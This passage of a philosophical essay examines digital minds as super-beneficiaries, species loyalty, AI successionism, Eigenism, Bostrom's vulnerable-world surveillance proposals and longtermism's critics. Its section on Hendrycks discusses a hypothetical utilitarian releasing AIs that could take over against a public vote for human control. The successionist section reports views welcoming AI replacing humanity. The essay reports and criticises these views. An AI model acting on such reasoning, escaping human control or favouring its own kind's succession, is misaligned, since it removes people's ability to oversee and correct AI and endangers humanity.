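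Each digital mind's life could also be better than a human life. Evolution made us grow bored with pleasures, and it may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no meal or mating gains it nearly as much in the same time. Designers of digital minds could leave out these limits. If well-being consists in getting what we want, they could build minds with easily satisfied desires, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. If it consists in friendship, achievement and virtue, digital minds might surpass us in those too. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that on most popular theories of well-being, a mature civilisation could produce far more of it by investing in digital minds than in human beings.

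*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* defines a super-beneficiary as an individual who gains more than any human could, but its first reason for expecting such beings is that digital minds would be numerous. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, complains that this runs two claims together. Contractualists have to separate them because they refuse to add up many small benefits, but that refusal would not protect humans for long. If a million digital minds each face deletion, each may have as strong a complaint as a starving person, and their numbers would break the tie. And if a single machine could live a thousand subjective years on what keeps a person alive for one, its complaint alone might be the stronger. A humanist who relies only on the separateness of persons therefore has little to say against a real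 super-beneficiary.

### The 99.99 per cent compromise

Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian should give them everything and "let humanity perish" if we are no longer useful. They present this as a consequence of simple utilitarianism and do not recommend it.

They think many people who aren't utilitarians would face a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income because machines have taken their jobs. If digital minds have an equal claim and multiply quickly, an equal payment soon falls below what a human needs to live. Paying humans more would favour them over minds with the same status and perhaps greater need. Limiting how fast digital minds reproduce would restrict a freedom we allow ourselves. Under majority rule, digital minds could also outvote us on taxes and property.

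Shulman and Bostrom then compare three ways of dividing resources. For each point of view, the table gives their estimates of how good each would be, as a percentage of the best one.

| Policy | Humans receive | Super-beneficiaries receive | For a total utilitarian | From an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | – | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100% | – |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% | Perhaps 90% or more |

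The utilitarian figure for C is sound if well-being rises in proportion to resources, but the human figure depends on how much richer the world becomes. One ten-thousandth of an economy 10,000 times the size of today's would give humanity as much as it has now, and the same share of an economy a million times the size would give it a hundred times as much.

But whether C is 90 per cent as good as A depends on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. Suppose each tenfold increase over today's wealth is worth as much to us as the last. Humans have 10,000 times less wealth in C than in A, a difference of four tenfold increases. C is then 90 per cent as good only if A offers forty such increases, which would make its economy 10⁴⁰ times the size of ours. The estimate must therefore assume that people would soon have nearly everything they wanted. That is plausible for food and housing, but less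 so for influence over the future.

Shulman and Bostrom use the comparison to argue for a compromise. They suggest making both A and B less likely in exchange for a better chance of C, partly in case either side is wrong about morality and partly to avoid conflict. Hendrycks objects that under C the machines get the cosmos and humans "get to live in a terrarium". He thinks that people who would accept this division would almost certainly choose the machines if they could not have both. That may be true of some utilitarians, but it doesn't follow from the proposal, because offering a compromise doesn't show what someone would choose if it failed.

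The bargain would be hard to keep. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it, and ask whether it would be wrong to design minds that consent. They see two differences between these minds and the designed children Habermas worried about. Programmers have to give a machine some preferences, because it has no natural default, and they might be able to do so without causing the inner conflict that a designed child could suffer. Humans would then be a protected minority with expensive needs, which Shulman and Bostrom compare to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The comparison concerns comfort and security, but some people also want humanity to go on governing itself, which no share of resources guarantees.

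### Bernard Williams on the human prejudice

Shulman and Bostrom mention the view that a species may favour its own members, citing Bernard Williams. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams (2006) argues that we can put human beings first without claiming that they have greater cosmic importance.

Williams thinks that people who demand a justification for this preference have often inherited an old belief that humanity has a definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers in the tradition of Petrarch thought we were the finest of creatures. Luther thought we were wretched, but believed that God cared intensely about our condition. Bertrand Russell dwelt on the size of the universe and the shortness of human life, as though they showed that we had very little importance. Williams thinks we have no such importance, high or low, because the universe has no point of view from which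 to judge us.

Human beings can matter to one another even if they have no special importance in the universe. Someone who saves a child before a dog may mean only that the child matters more to us. Critics who take this as a claim that humans matter more to the universe have misunderstood it.

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that "she's human" is too little to count as a reason and resembles "he's white". Williams replies that the two work differently. Few racists thought that skin colour was enough by itself. When they had to defend themselves, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and helped to keep the system going. By contrast, we send help to people in a burning building without first asking how intelligent or moral they are.

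Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who popularized the charge of "speciesism", would judge each individual by properties such as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy instead of species membership. Williams asks why those properties should count if being human does not. They might count because we value them, but we value humanity too. Or they might count because the universe is simply better for containing them, but that answer relies again on the idea of cosmic importance. Bostrom likewise needs to explain why intelligence gives the future its value and humanity doesn't.

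Singer himself answers that suffering matters wherever it occurs. Utilitarians often illustrate this with an ideal observer who knows of all suffering and cares about all of it equally. Williams asks what it would be like to take on every creature's pain at once, as vividly as our own. He thinks this would be unendurable, and that anyone who acted on that pain would destroy the planet if they could. This seems unfair, because an observer who also took on everyone's happiness might want the planet to continue. A judge can also treat people impartially without feeling what each of them feels. Williams is more convincing when he says that our sanity depends on limited sympathy and that we can extend it gradually. He counts concern for animals as part of being humane.

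### Which side are you on?

People rarely talk about loyalty to their species, so one might doubt that such an ideal exists. To explain why they rarely mention it, Williams imagines aliens who land on Earth and can talk and reason with us.

If the aliens want to destroy us, we defend ourselves and need no theory. His other cases are harder. One group of aliens is kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seethe with what look like worms, and wants to live closely with us. Another looks pleasant enough and is much better than we are at running peaceful societies. These aliens have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our peculiarities.

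Williams expects humanity to split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", which everyone would understand as an ethical appeal. He concludes that we already have the idea of loyalty to our species. We seldom need to put it into words because no other creature on Earth could answer with a loyalty of its own.

Williams then makes the case harder by supposing that these fair-minded aliens conclude that our part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes us. Collaborators who accept only the principles they share with the aliens might have to agree, and they could not be sure that any reluctance they felt wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left at that point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

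The story shows that loyalty to humanity makes sense, but not that it should always take priority. Williams says that we can argue about the merits of any such loyalty, and some of our peculiarities are not worth keeping. Unlike his aliens, super-beneficiaries will not arrive unless we build them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that we have reason not to create beings with stronger claims than ours, because we would then owe them so much. This lets a partial humanist avoid the dilemma before anyone has to choose a side.

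### Whether partiality to humans resembles racism

Singer replied in "Speciesism and Moral Status" (2009) that Williams's last question is familiar from wars and ethnic conflicts, where people use it to make any doubt look like treason. Julian Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. In *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Grau defends Williams's conclusion against both of them. Shulman and Bostrom raise the same worry about machines, asking whether discriminating in favour of humans would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy.

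Williams's defense of loyalty to our species works better for animals than for machines. He points out that the only question between us and animals is how we should treat them, since they can't take part in the discussion. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how whites should treat them is already prejudiced. A conscious machine that could argue with us would resemble the black people in this comparison rather than the animals, and Williams says as much about the aliens he imagines. So loyalty to our species would not justify keeping such machines as property or ignoring their pain.

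Loyalty to humanity could still justify wanting humanity to continue. Welsh speakers can want their language to survive without thinking that English speakers are worth less, and we don't call this racism so long as they oppress nobody. Williams observes that many people distrust group loyalty in the powerful but sympathise with it in the weak. Humans would have power over the first conscious machines they made, and could use loyalty to their own kind as an excuse for domination. If humans later became the weaker group, as they might, that loyalty could become a minority's reasonable wish to survive.

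A person who accepts this kind of partiality can still put humanity's survival first. On this view, no population of machines, however large or happy, would make up for the loss of humanity. Cohen's bias towards existing valuable things gives some support to the same conclusion for a different reason.

### People who would welcome a successor

Some technologists do not think the future has to be human. According to the AI Frontiers essay, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, was asked about AI causing human extinction and answered that if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports the MIT professor Max Tegmark's recollection that, at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page defended digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution. The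 entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks AI development should aim to create a "worthy successor" to humankind.

Hendrycks distinguishes two arguments for successionism. Utilitarians may favour machines because machines could be happier than humans. Accelerationists want more intelligence, complexity and energy use, and often say that evolution is heading that way in any case. The accelerationist argument is much weaker, because the direction of evolution doesn't give anyone a duty to help it along.

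Futurism points out a tension in the successionists' position. They treat humanity as expendable, yet they assume that conscious beings have an important part to play in the universe. Williams would recognise this as the old belief in humanity's cosmic importance, with machines substituted for humans. This criticism fits Page and Sutton better than it fits utilitarians, who can say that happiness matters to whoever feels it, even if it has no cosmic importance.

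The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", which makes succession sound like an ordinary inheritance. But as Jan Kulveit points out in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, most parents want their actual children to inherit too. He adds that since most people would refuse succession, its supporters could get their way only by force or trickery. He also accuses them of moving between the claim that some kind of succession, in the distant future and after much reflection, would be good and the claim that the kind we are likely to get if nobody prevents it would be good. The first claim may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it.

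Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionism spreads. People who build AI often know the arguments that it may be disastrous, and they also want to think well of themselves. Successionism eases this conflict by presenting a possible catastrophe as a heroic achievement. Kulveit acknowledges that this doesn't show that the idea is false. One reader replied that a critic could write much the same analysis of people who worry about AI safety.

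### Hendrycks on utilitarians in AI companies

Hendrycks thinks the utilitarian route is the more dangerous one, because utilitarians have more influence in the industry and their view sounds kind. Total utilitarianism, he argues, requires us to give equal weight to equal well-being in any species. If AIs can feel, and can feel more pleasure per unit of energy than humans do, the theory implies that we should favour them. He believes that people with such views hold senior posts at leading AI companies, so their philosophy could affect everyone.

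He doesn't claim that any of them wants humans to die out, and allows that perhaps none would endorse it. He worries about a forced choice. If the public voted to keep AI permanently under human control, a utilitarian might see this as locking in a much worse future and be tempted to release AIs that could take over, even at some risk of extinction. This is a fair criticism of the theory, since someone who cares only about total well-being would have to consider releasing them.

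Hendrycks's evidence about actual people is weaker. He lists friendships, marriages and former jobs that connect staff at Anthropic with effective altruism, and says that effective altruists lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These ties show where people met and what they have read, but not what any of them would do in the forced choice. He also quotes Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who supports handing control to reflective AIs, and Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. As Hendrycks notes, Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by one person, not with democracy.

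The only numbers come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 5 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AIs will be fitter to survive, and that about 10 per cent are comfortable with it because they think AIs will be morally superior. The essay describes no survey behind these estimates, so we cannot tell how people were chosen, what they were asked or how large the error might be. Even if the estimates are right, the 10 per cent who expect AIs to be morally superior may not all be utilitarians.

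Hendrycks says that the vast majority of the public rejects the utilitarian worldview. Most of the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed called extinction bad, but the question did not specify what, if anything, would come after us.

Effective altruists have replied that their movement worries almost obsessively about human extinction. They add that a utilitarian has several reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control. AIs may feel nothing, or may suffer. An AI with the wrong goals would not pursue anyone's happiness, including its own, so even someone who wanted a world of blissful machines would first have to work out how to align them. They also argue that an unwelcome conclusion can still be true, as it was when impartial moralists told slave owners to free their slaves.

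These are good reasons for caution now, but they all depend on facts that could change. If researchers established that certain machines were conscious, happy and reliably good, most of them would no longer apply. Williams's appeal to loyalty to humanity would still apply, and this is where the humanist and the cautious utilitarian ultimately disagree.

Hendrycks also wants the US government to block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" once AI companies depend less on human talent. A humanist might hesitate to let a government judge researchers by their moral philosophy.

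### Eigenism and care that depends on connection

Hendrycks offers his own alternative to impartiality. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that each of us should care about others in proportion to how much of our own identity they carry:

*S* = Σ (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is a being's well-being, *c* is its connectedness to the person choosing, and Σ adds up the results for everyone. Hendrycks wants a weighting between egoism, where *c* is 1 for yourself and 0 for everybody else, and utilitarianism, where *c* is the same for all.

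He treats a person's identity as a pattern of information and divides the credit for each piece among all those who carry it. Suppose Ana's pattern has ten equal pieces. She alone carries six, shares two with her husband, and shares the last two, her language and general knowledge, with a billion people. Ana's weight is then about 0.7, her husband's about 0.1, and each of the others' one five-billionth.

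Hendrycks estimates weights for a typical person, using guesses about how much time and private history people share:

| Who | How many | Weight of each | Weight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 1 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 1 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 1 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Strangers of the same culture | 300 million | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0022 |
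| Foreign strangers | 7.8 billion | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0049 |

Now suppose this person can either raise the dog's well-being by one unit or raise every foreign stranger's by 0.7 of a unit:

Dog: 0.0038 × 1 = 0.0038

Foreign strangers: 0.0049 × 0.7 ≈ 0.0034

The formula ranks the dog above 7.8 billion people. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative and argues that strangers together carry enough weight to justify policies that help millions of them. But he wants the theory to capture common sense, and few people would say this result does.

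The weights also favour one's own group. A stranger from the same culture counts about twelve times as much as a foreigner. Some effective altruists object that if similarity earns concern, we should also care more about people of our own sex or race. Hendrycks answers that race makes a negligible difference. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* that it should make none. He also argues that we should help our wives and children for their own sake, not because they are partly us. He complains that the theory makes a person 360 billion times as important as a foreign stranger, though the weights in the table give a ratio of about 916 billion.

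Eigenism is also a doubtful defence against replacement. Hendrycks points out that when many similar beings share a piece of the pattern, they only divide the credit for it. Suppose a flourishing community has an average well-being of 10, and general knowledge makes up 20 per cent of its pattern. If vast numbers of AIs arrive with that knowledge and a well-being of 1, they can take over at most that 20 per cent:

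(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 1) = 8.2

However many come, the total falls from 10 towards 8.2, so by this formula the community should keep them out. But super-beneficiaries could be far happier than we are. If each AI had a well-being of 1,000, the total would rise to 208. If only the AIs could survive, it would be 200, still twenty times what the humans had alone. Hendrycks could say that AIs would share much less with us than I have assumed, but even at 2 per cent they would still come out ahead. His formula does not rule out replacing us with very happy machines, though it does rule out replacing us with large numbers of barely happy ones.

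The theory does not single out human beings either. A sentient AI companion has more than three times the weight of a best friend, and about fourteen times that of all foreign strangers together. Shulman and Bostrom foresaw this difficulty, pointing out that if we may favour those who share our lives, we may end up closer to the AIs that work beside us than to people on the other side of the world. Hendrycks welcomes such ties because he hopes that an AI that shares a long private history with particular people would protect them as part of itself. Such ties might make machines safer, but they give a lonely person with a devoted machine little reason to care whether distant strangers survive.

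### What humanists would be defending

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) to calling a system "superhuman" for solving problems faster than people do. At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be more than human. In her view, people who use the word, whether to promise a triumph or to warn of doom, encourage us to think of ourselves as slow calculators.

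AI systems have become far more capable since then, but that doesn't refute Vallor's argument that being human was never mainly a matter of performance. Evidence that machines were conscious would weaken her argument more, because it depends on their having no feelings. Shulman and Bostrom start from the case she doesn't cover, in which machines do have feelings.

Vallor's humanism also differs from the older kind that appeals to a fixed human nature. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she borrows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have to keep making themselves. Someone who holds this view can oppose handing the future to machines without insisting that people stay as they are, and so need not share Kass's objections to enhancement.

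The call for humanists to organise has become more explicit. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too open to giving AI control of the future, and that humanists should now take the lead. Humanists could agree fairly easily to oppose the replacement of humans, but they would find it harder to agree on which changes to human beings amount to replacement, since Leo XIV wants to keep limits that Vallor's self-making people might choose to give up.

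## Rights and public consent when survival comes first

Humanists who want to stop machines from replacing people would need laws to do it, as would strategists trying to stop an engineered plague. Officials would have to inspect laboratories and punish people who refused to cooperate. Greaves and MacAskill's principle about what we owe the far future covers only options that break no serious side constraint, and a government that watches everyone to prevent a catastrophe may break such a constraint.

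### Bostrom's urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. So far most of the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and we can't uninvent a technology once we have it.

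In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments might have closed every physics department, but sooner or later someone would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

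Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless we leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably settle the gravest conflicts between states. People also have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He distinguishes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

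| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by causing mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that make it safe to strike first |
| 2b | Many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours |
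| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that well-meaning people overlook | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. About 1.2 billion people would die in the first case, and humanity could still recover. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the lives of people not yet born, and humanists can't dismiss it on the grounds that they reject his calculations about the far future.

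### Policing everyone

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The first is to restrict technology. Ending all technological development would be hugely expensive and, on his own definition, an existential catastrophe, while slowing only the most dangerous technologies buys time but does not remove a lasting danger. The second is to change people's motives, which wouldn't achieve much. He suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might lower the type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a powerful enough weapon needs only one user. That leaves much more effective policing within states and much stronger global governance.

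To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. If software detects suspicious behaviour, an official watches the recording and may question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other officials monitor the watchers. He estimates that if the tags cost $140 per person a year, the scheme would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

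One country that refused to adopt the necessary controls could endanger all the others. Bostrom thinks that if a single malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that rejected those controls because of a constitutional right to privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates, and some global body would have to make it comply. He adds that a superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would also be sufficient as far as his vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned.

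Bostrom doesn't recommend any of this outright. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that a despot could use universal surveillance to prevent rebellion, that an intolerant majority could use it against people who live differently, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He concludes that we have a reason to build these powers but leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it.

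A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people often miss the conditions Bostrom sets, and that he says only that mass surveillance would be necessary if a sufficiently dangerous invention appeared. But Bostrom also makes an argument about timing that applies before any such invention exists. If someone published simple instructions for a plague, governments might have days or hours to react, too little time to build a surveillance system. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. He suggests that several independent bodies should have to approve each use, and that a careful project begun in calm times may be safer than one begun in a panic.

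Few humanists would object to his more modest proposals. These include background checks for people who work in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines.

Bostrom asks whether the consequences of doing nothing are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government. Someone who believes in side constraints would first ask whether a state may treat people this way at all.

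### The hijacked airliner

German judges had to answer a question of that kind in a case where respecting dignity could have led to thousands of deaths. In January 2003, less than a year and a half after the 11 September attacks, an armed man in a small aircraft circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Parliament later passed an Aviation Security Act, which allowed the defence minister to have an aircraft shot down if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent it. Six people who often flew complained that the state could now kill them for being the victims of a crime.

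Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (1 BvR 357/05), declared the provision void. It ruled on the technical ground that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons to prevent a disaster of this kind. It also held that shooting down an airliner with innocent people aboard violates their right to life and their dignity.

Suppose an airliner with 200 innocent people aboard is ten minutes away from a stadium that holds 5,000, whose spectators have 40 years left on average. If we shoot it down over empty fields, we can compare the life lost with the life saved:

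200 people × 10 minutes ≈ 33 hours lost

5,000 people × 40 years = 200,000 years saved

The judges would have rejected this calculation. They agreed that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground and can usually choose how to do so, but only by means that the constitution allows. The passengers are also entitled to the state's protection. The state may not shoot them down, even if there were another 50,000 people in the stadium, because that would treat them as "mere objects" of an operation to rescue others.

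Defenders of the law had argued that the passengers were doomed anyway, but the court held that everyone's life and dignity have the same protection, however long the person has left. It added that people on the ground can rarely be sure that the passengers are doomed. Germany's pilots' association had told the court that fighter pilots can see little inside an airliner, so the hijackers' aims often remain guesswork. The man over Frankfurt turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed. The court thought such uncertainty made the killing worse, but it would have objected even without it.

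The court also rejected the idea that passengers consent to this risk when they board, calling it "an entirely preposterous fiction". People might well have agreed to such a law beforehand if they didn't know whether they would be in the airliner or the stadium. The same reasoning favoured the small reduction in extinction risk over the certain rescue of a thousand people. But even if agreeing would have been sensible, we didn't necessarily agree, and the difference matters more when the state intends to kill us than when it decides how to spend its money.

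The claim that the state kills the passengers "as a means" is doubtful. A surgeon who kills a patient for his organs needs the patient, whereas the air force needs only to destroy the aircraft. It would fire even if no passengers were aboard, and it would welcome their survival. A constraint that forbade only the use of people as tools might therefore permit shooting down the aircraft. The judges seem to have had a broader constraint in mind, under which the state may not decide on its own that some innocent people will die so that others can live.

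This constraint still permits some force. The court held that shooting down an aircraft with only attackers aboard would not violate their dignity, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it at any time by turning back. For aircraft carrying anyone else, the court ruled only that parliament may not declare a shootdown lawful in advance. It declined to say how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the forbidden order anyway, which leaves room for something like Schweitzer's view that a person might have to act and still be guilty.

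### The case the court left open

Some lawyers had argued that citizens must sacrifice their lives if nothing else can protect the community and its legal order from an attack meant to destroy both. The court did not decide whether such a duty exists, because the hijackings the Act covers, even political ones, do not threaten the existence of the state. The legal scholar Lepsius sums up the court's answer on whether the constitution permits such provisions as "definitely not". He is right about this law, but the court did not extend that answer to an attack on the whole political community.

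That case is also the closest to existential risk. A strategist could argue that extinction would end every legal order, so if stopping an attempt to overthrow the state can justify such a sacrifice, preventing extinction must too. The argument has some force, but it would support much less than the survival-first strategy. A duty to defend one's community does not depend on how many people will belong to it later, so the 10¹⁶ future lives would add nothing. The court also described a sacrifice that is the only way to stop an actual attack. A programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would not meet that description, and an approaching asteroid or a laboratory accident is not an attack.

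Philosophers who defend side constraints have been just as reluctant to settle the matter. Nozick wrote in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether we may violate these constraints to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror".

Most measures that Bostrom discusses would not kill anyone, but some would harm innocent people. He predicts that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The state would imprison them because it could not tell them apart from the plotter. The court's reason for letting the state shoot at attackers was that attackers can turn back, which does not apply to innocent prisoners because they have no plot to abandon.

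Imprisonment differs from death because the state can release people and compensate them. We also accept quarantine, which confines people who have done nothing wrong, although a person in quarantine may be infectious. The ruling therefore doesn't show that preventive detention is always wrong, but it does suggest that a defender must justify it to each prisoner, and that comparing a hundred prisoners with a million people saved is not enough. Compulsory freedom tags are harder to judge, because the court said that whether the state treats someone as an object depends on the circumstances, and a tag that everyone wears singles nobody out.

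### Torres's charge and Balwit's reply

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks the reasoning behind the strategy could excuse much worse things than surveillance. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres quotes Bostrom describing history's worst disasters, including the world wars, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom also called a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres argues that people who think like this trivialise past atrocities, including the Holocaust, and give themselves a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimise future ones.

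In a later New Statesman article, Torres compared longtermism with utopian movements that became violent. Those movements combined a vision of a future with almost unlimited value and a belief that the end can justify the means, and Torres finds both in longtermism.

Avital Balwit, who worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that Torres had quoted selectively. Torres had left out two qualifications. Bostrom began his sentence about making existential risk reduction priority "number one, two, three and four" with "for standard utilitarians", and Balwit says Bostrom isn't one. Straight after the remark about a small misstep, Bostrom wrote that we should perhaps regard both a collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

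Balwit made a similar complaint about Torres's reading of a passage by Nick Beckstead, another longtermist philosopher. Beckstead had written that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Torres saw this as support for white supremacy. Balwit answered that Beckstead valued the lives themselves equally and was discussing their effects on later generations, since people in rich countries tend to produce more innovation. In practice other things are not equal, because donations go further in poor countries. Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty as a student earning about $20,000 a year.

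Torres responded that the criticism was aimed at a view, not at anyone's character, and that Peter Singer had also discussed the view as Bostrom's. Torres argued that Bostrom's theory does not depend on the words "unimaginably bad" but depends heavily on "existential risk" and maxipok, and that a theory that favours the rich even in principle has gone wrong, whatever its supporters do with their money. Torres also pointed out that Balwit was defending her employer, though this has no bearing on whether the quotations were complete.

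Balwit is right about the quotations. Anyone who read only Torres's article would think Bostrom was giving everyone an order, but he was describing what follows from one moral theory. The sentence about ripples also begins by calling the events tragic for the people affected. Bostrom was comparing the size of disasters and did not excuse anyone who caused them.

But Torres is right that the missing words change the tone more than the theory. If we followed only maxipok, a war that killed a billion people would matter only for its effect on the chance of a permanent catastrophe. Bostrom avoids this result because he recognises other moral ends, but he doesn't say how much they count when they conflict with maxipok. Haydn Belfield's *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* defends longtermism but accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom. He thinks newer versions of longtermism,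 such as Toby Ord's, avoid them.

Whether the reasoning could excuse a new atrocity depends on what we combine it with. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who generally supports longtermism, gave an example that Torres often cites. In it, the CIA tells the US president that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. Nobody knows who or where he is, but the president could remove the danger by destroying the country with nuclear weapons. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the attack would save ten billion lives in expectation and kill about 80 million people.

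Someone who calculates expected value carefully would refuse, since a nuclear attack on Germany would probably raise the risk of a wider war by much more than one in a million. But if we change the example so that the attack carries no such risk, that reason for refusing disappears. Someone who accepts side constraints can still refuse. The texts therefore support the narrow charge that expected value alone would permit mass killing. They do not support the claim that longtermists in general must approve of it, and Greaves and MacAskill's principle excludes it if we count a ban on killing innocent people as a serious side constraint.

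Torres sometimes moves too quickly between failing to save people and killing them, for instance when saying that Bostrom's figures make it right to "sacrifice billions of living human beings". Bostrom compared reducing a risk with saving a billion lives. Failing to save people is different from killing them, unless we judge acts only by their results.

Some evidence suggests that people who fear extinction can think this way. According to the Taipei Times (2023), a Twitter user asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to stop a superintelligent machine from coming into existence. He replied that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", but later deleted the post. Taken literally, this means he would accept the deaths of nearly everyone alive. One deleted post doesn't show what he would think on reflection, let alone what other people would do.

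Balwit counters that longtermists often give to charity or avoid meat, that their organisations publish warnings against doing harm for a good cause, and that several of their philosophers have written about the dangers of following expected value too strictly. Torres broke off the rejoinder before reaching that part of her reply. Her evidence is reassuring about the people who hold the view now, but officials who adopt a survival-first policy later may have read only the expected-value calculations.

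### Who decides what humanity should survive for

Even a strategy that respected every side constraint could be undemocratic. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small group has defined both the dangers and the good future those dangers threaten. The group's outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", combines utilitarianism, transhumanism and longtermism, and defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, not by human extinction. Most people don't hold these views, although researchers in the field often speak for humanity as a whole. In the 2024 version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp add that the approach suits elites who are helping to create the risks.

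Some humanist critics accept that an unpopular theory may be true, but argue that relying on a single unusual theory is risky when we are so uncertain about morality, politics and the facts. They also worry that governments could use the fear of extinction to justify exceptional powers.

Their remedy is to separate questions that the definition of existential risk combines. Scientists can estimate how likely a pandemic is to kill everyone without deciding how bad extinction would be or what sort of society is worth having. This separation would help with the dispute between Bostrom and his humanist critics over a permanent ban on enhancement. Both sides could use the same estimate of how much the ban would lower the risk of extinction, then argue openly about whether staying human would be a loss.

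A longtermist might reply that a small field with unusual values does no harm, because people with more ordinary values control almost everything else. This is a good defence of a research institute or a charity, but not of a policy that everyone must obey, such as wearing a freedom tag. A government that put preventing extinction first would need to persuade or overrule the Americans who ranked it behind healthcare and education.

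Democratic approval isn't enough to protect people's rights, however. An elected parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, and Bostrom may be right that a frightened public would vote to imprison a hundred innocent people for every plotter. People not yet born also can't vote on a surveillance system they may be unable to dismantle, which gives the living a power over them much like the one Lewis feared.

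AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, makes a related argument about AI in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In the paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to what they call an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a policy that aims to prevent it can look politically neutral. But planners can easily multiply a small probability by trillions of people, and they have no similar way to count an insult to someone's dignity. They therefore tend to leave out considerations that are hard to count, even if nobody has argued that these matter less.

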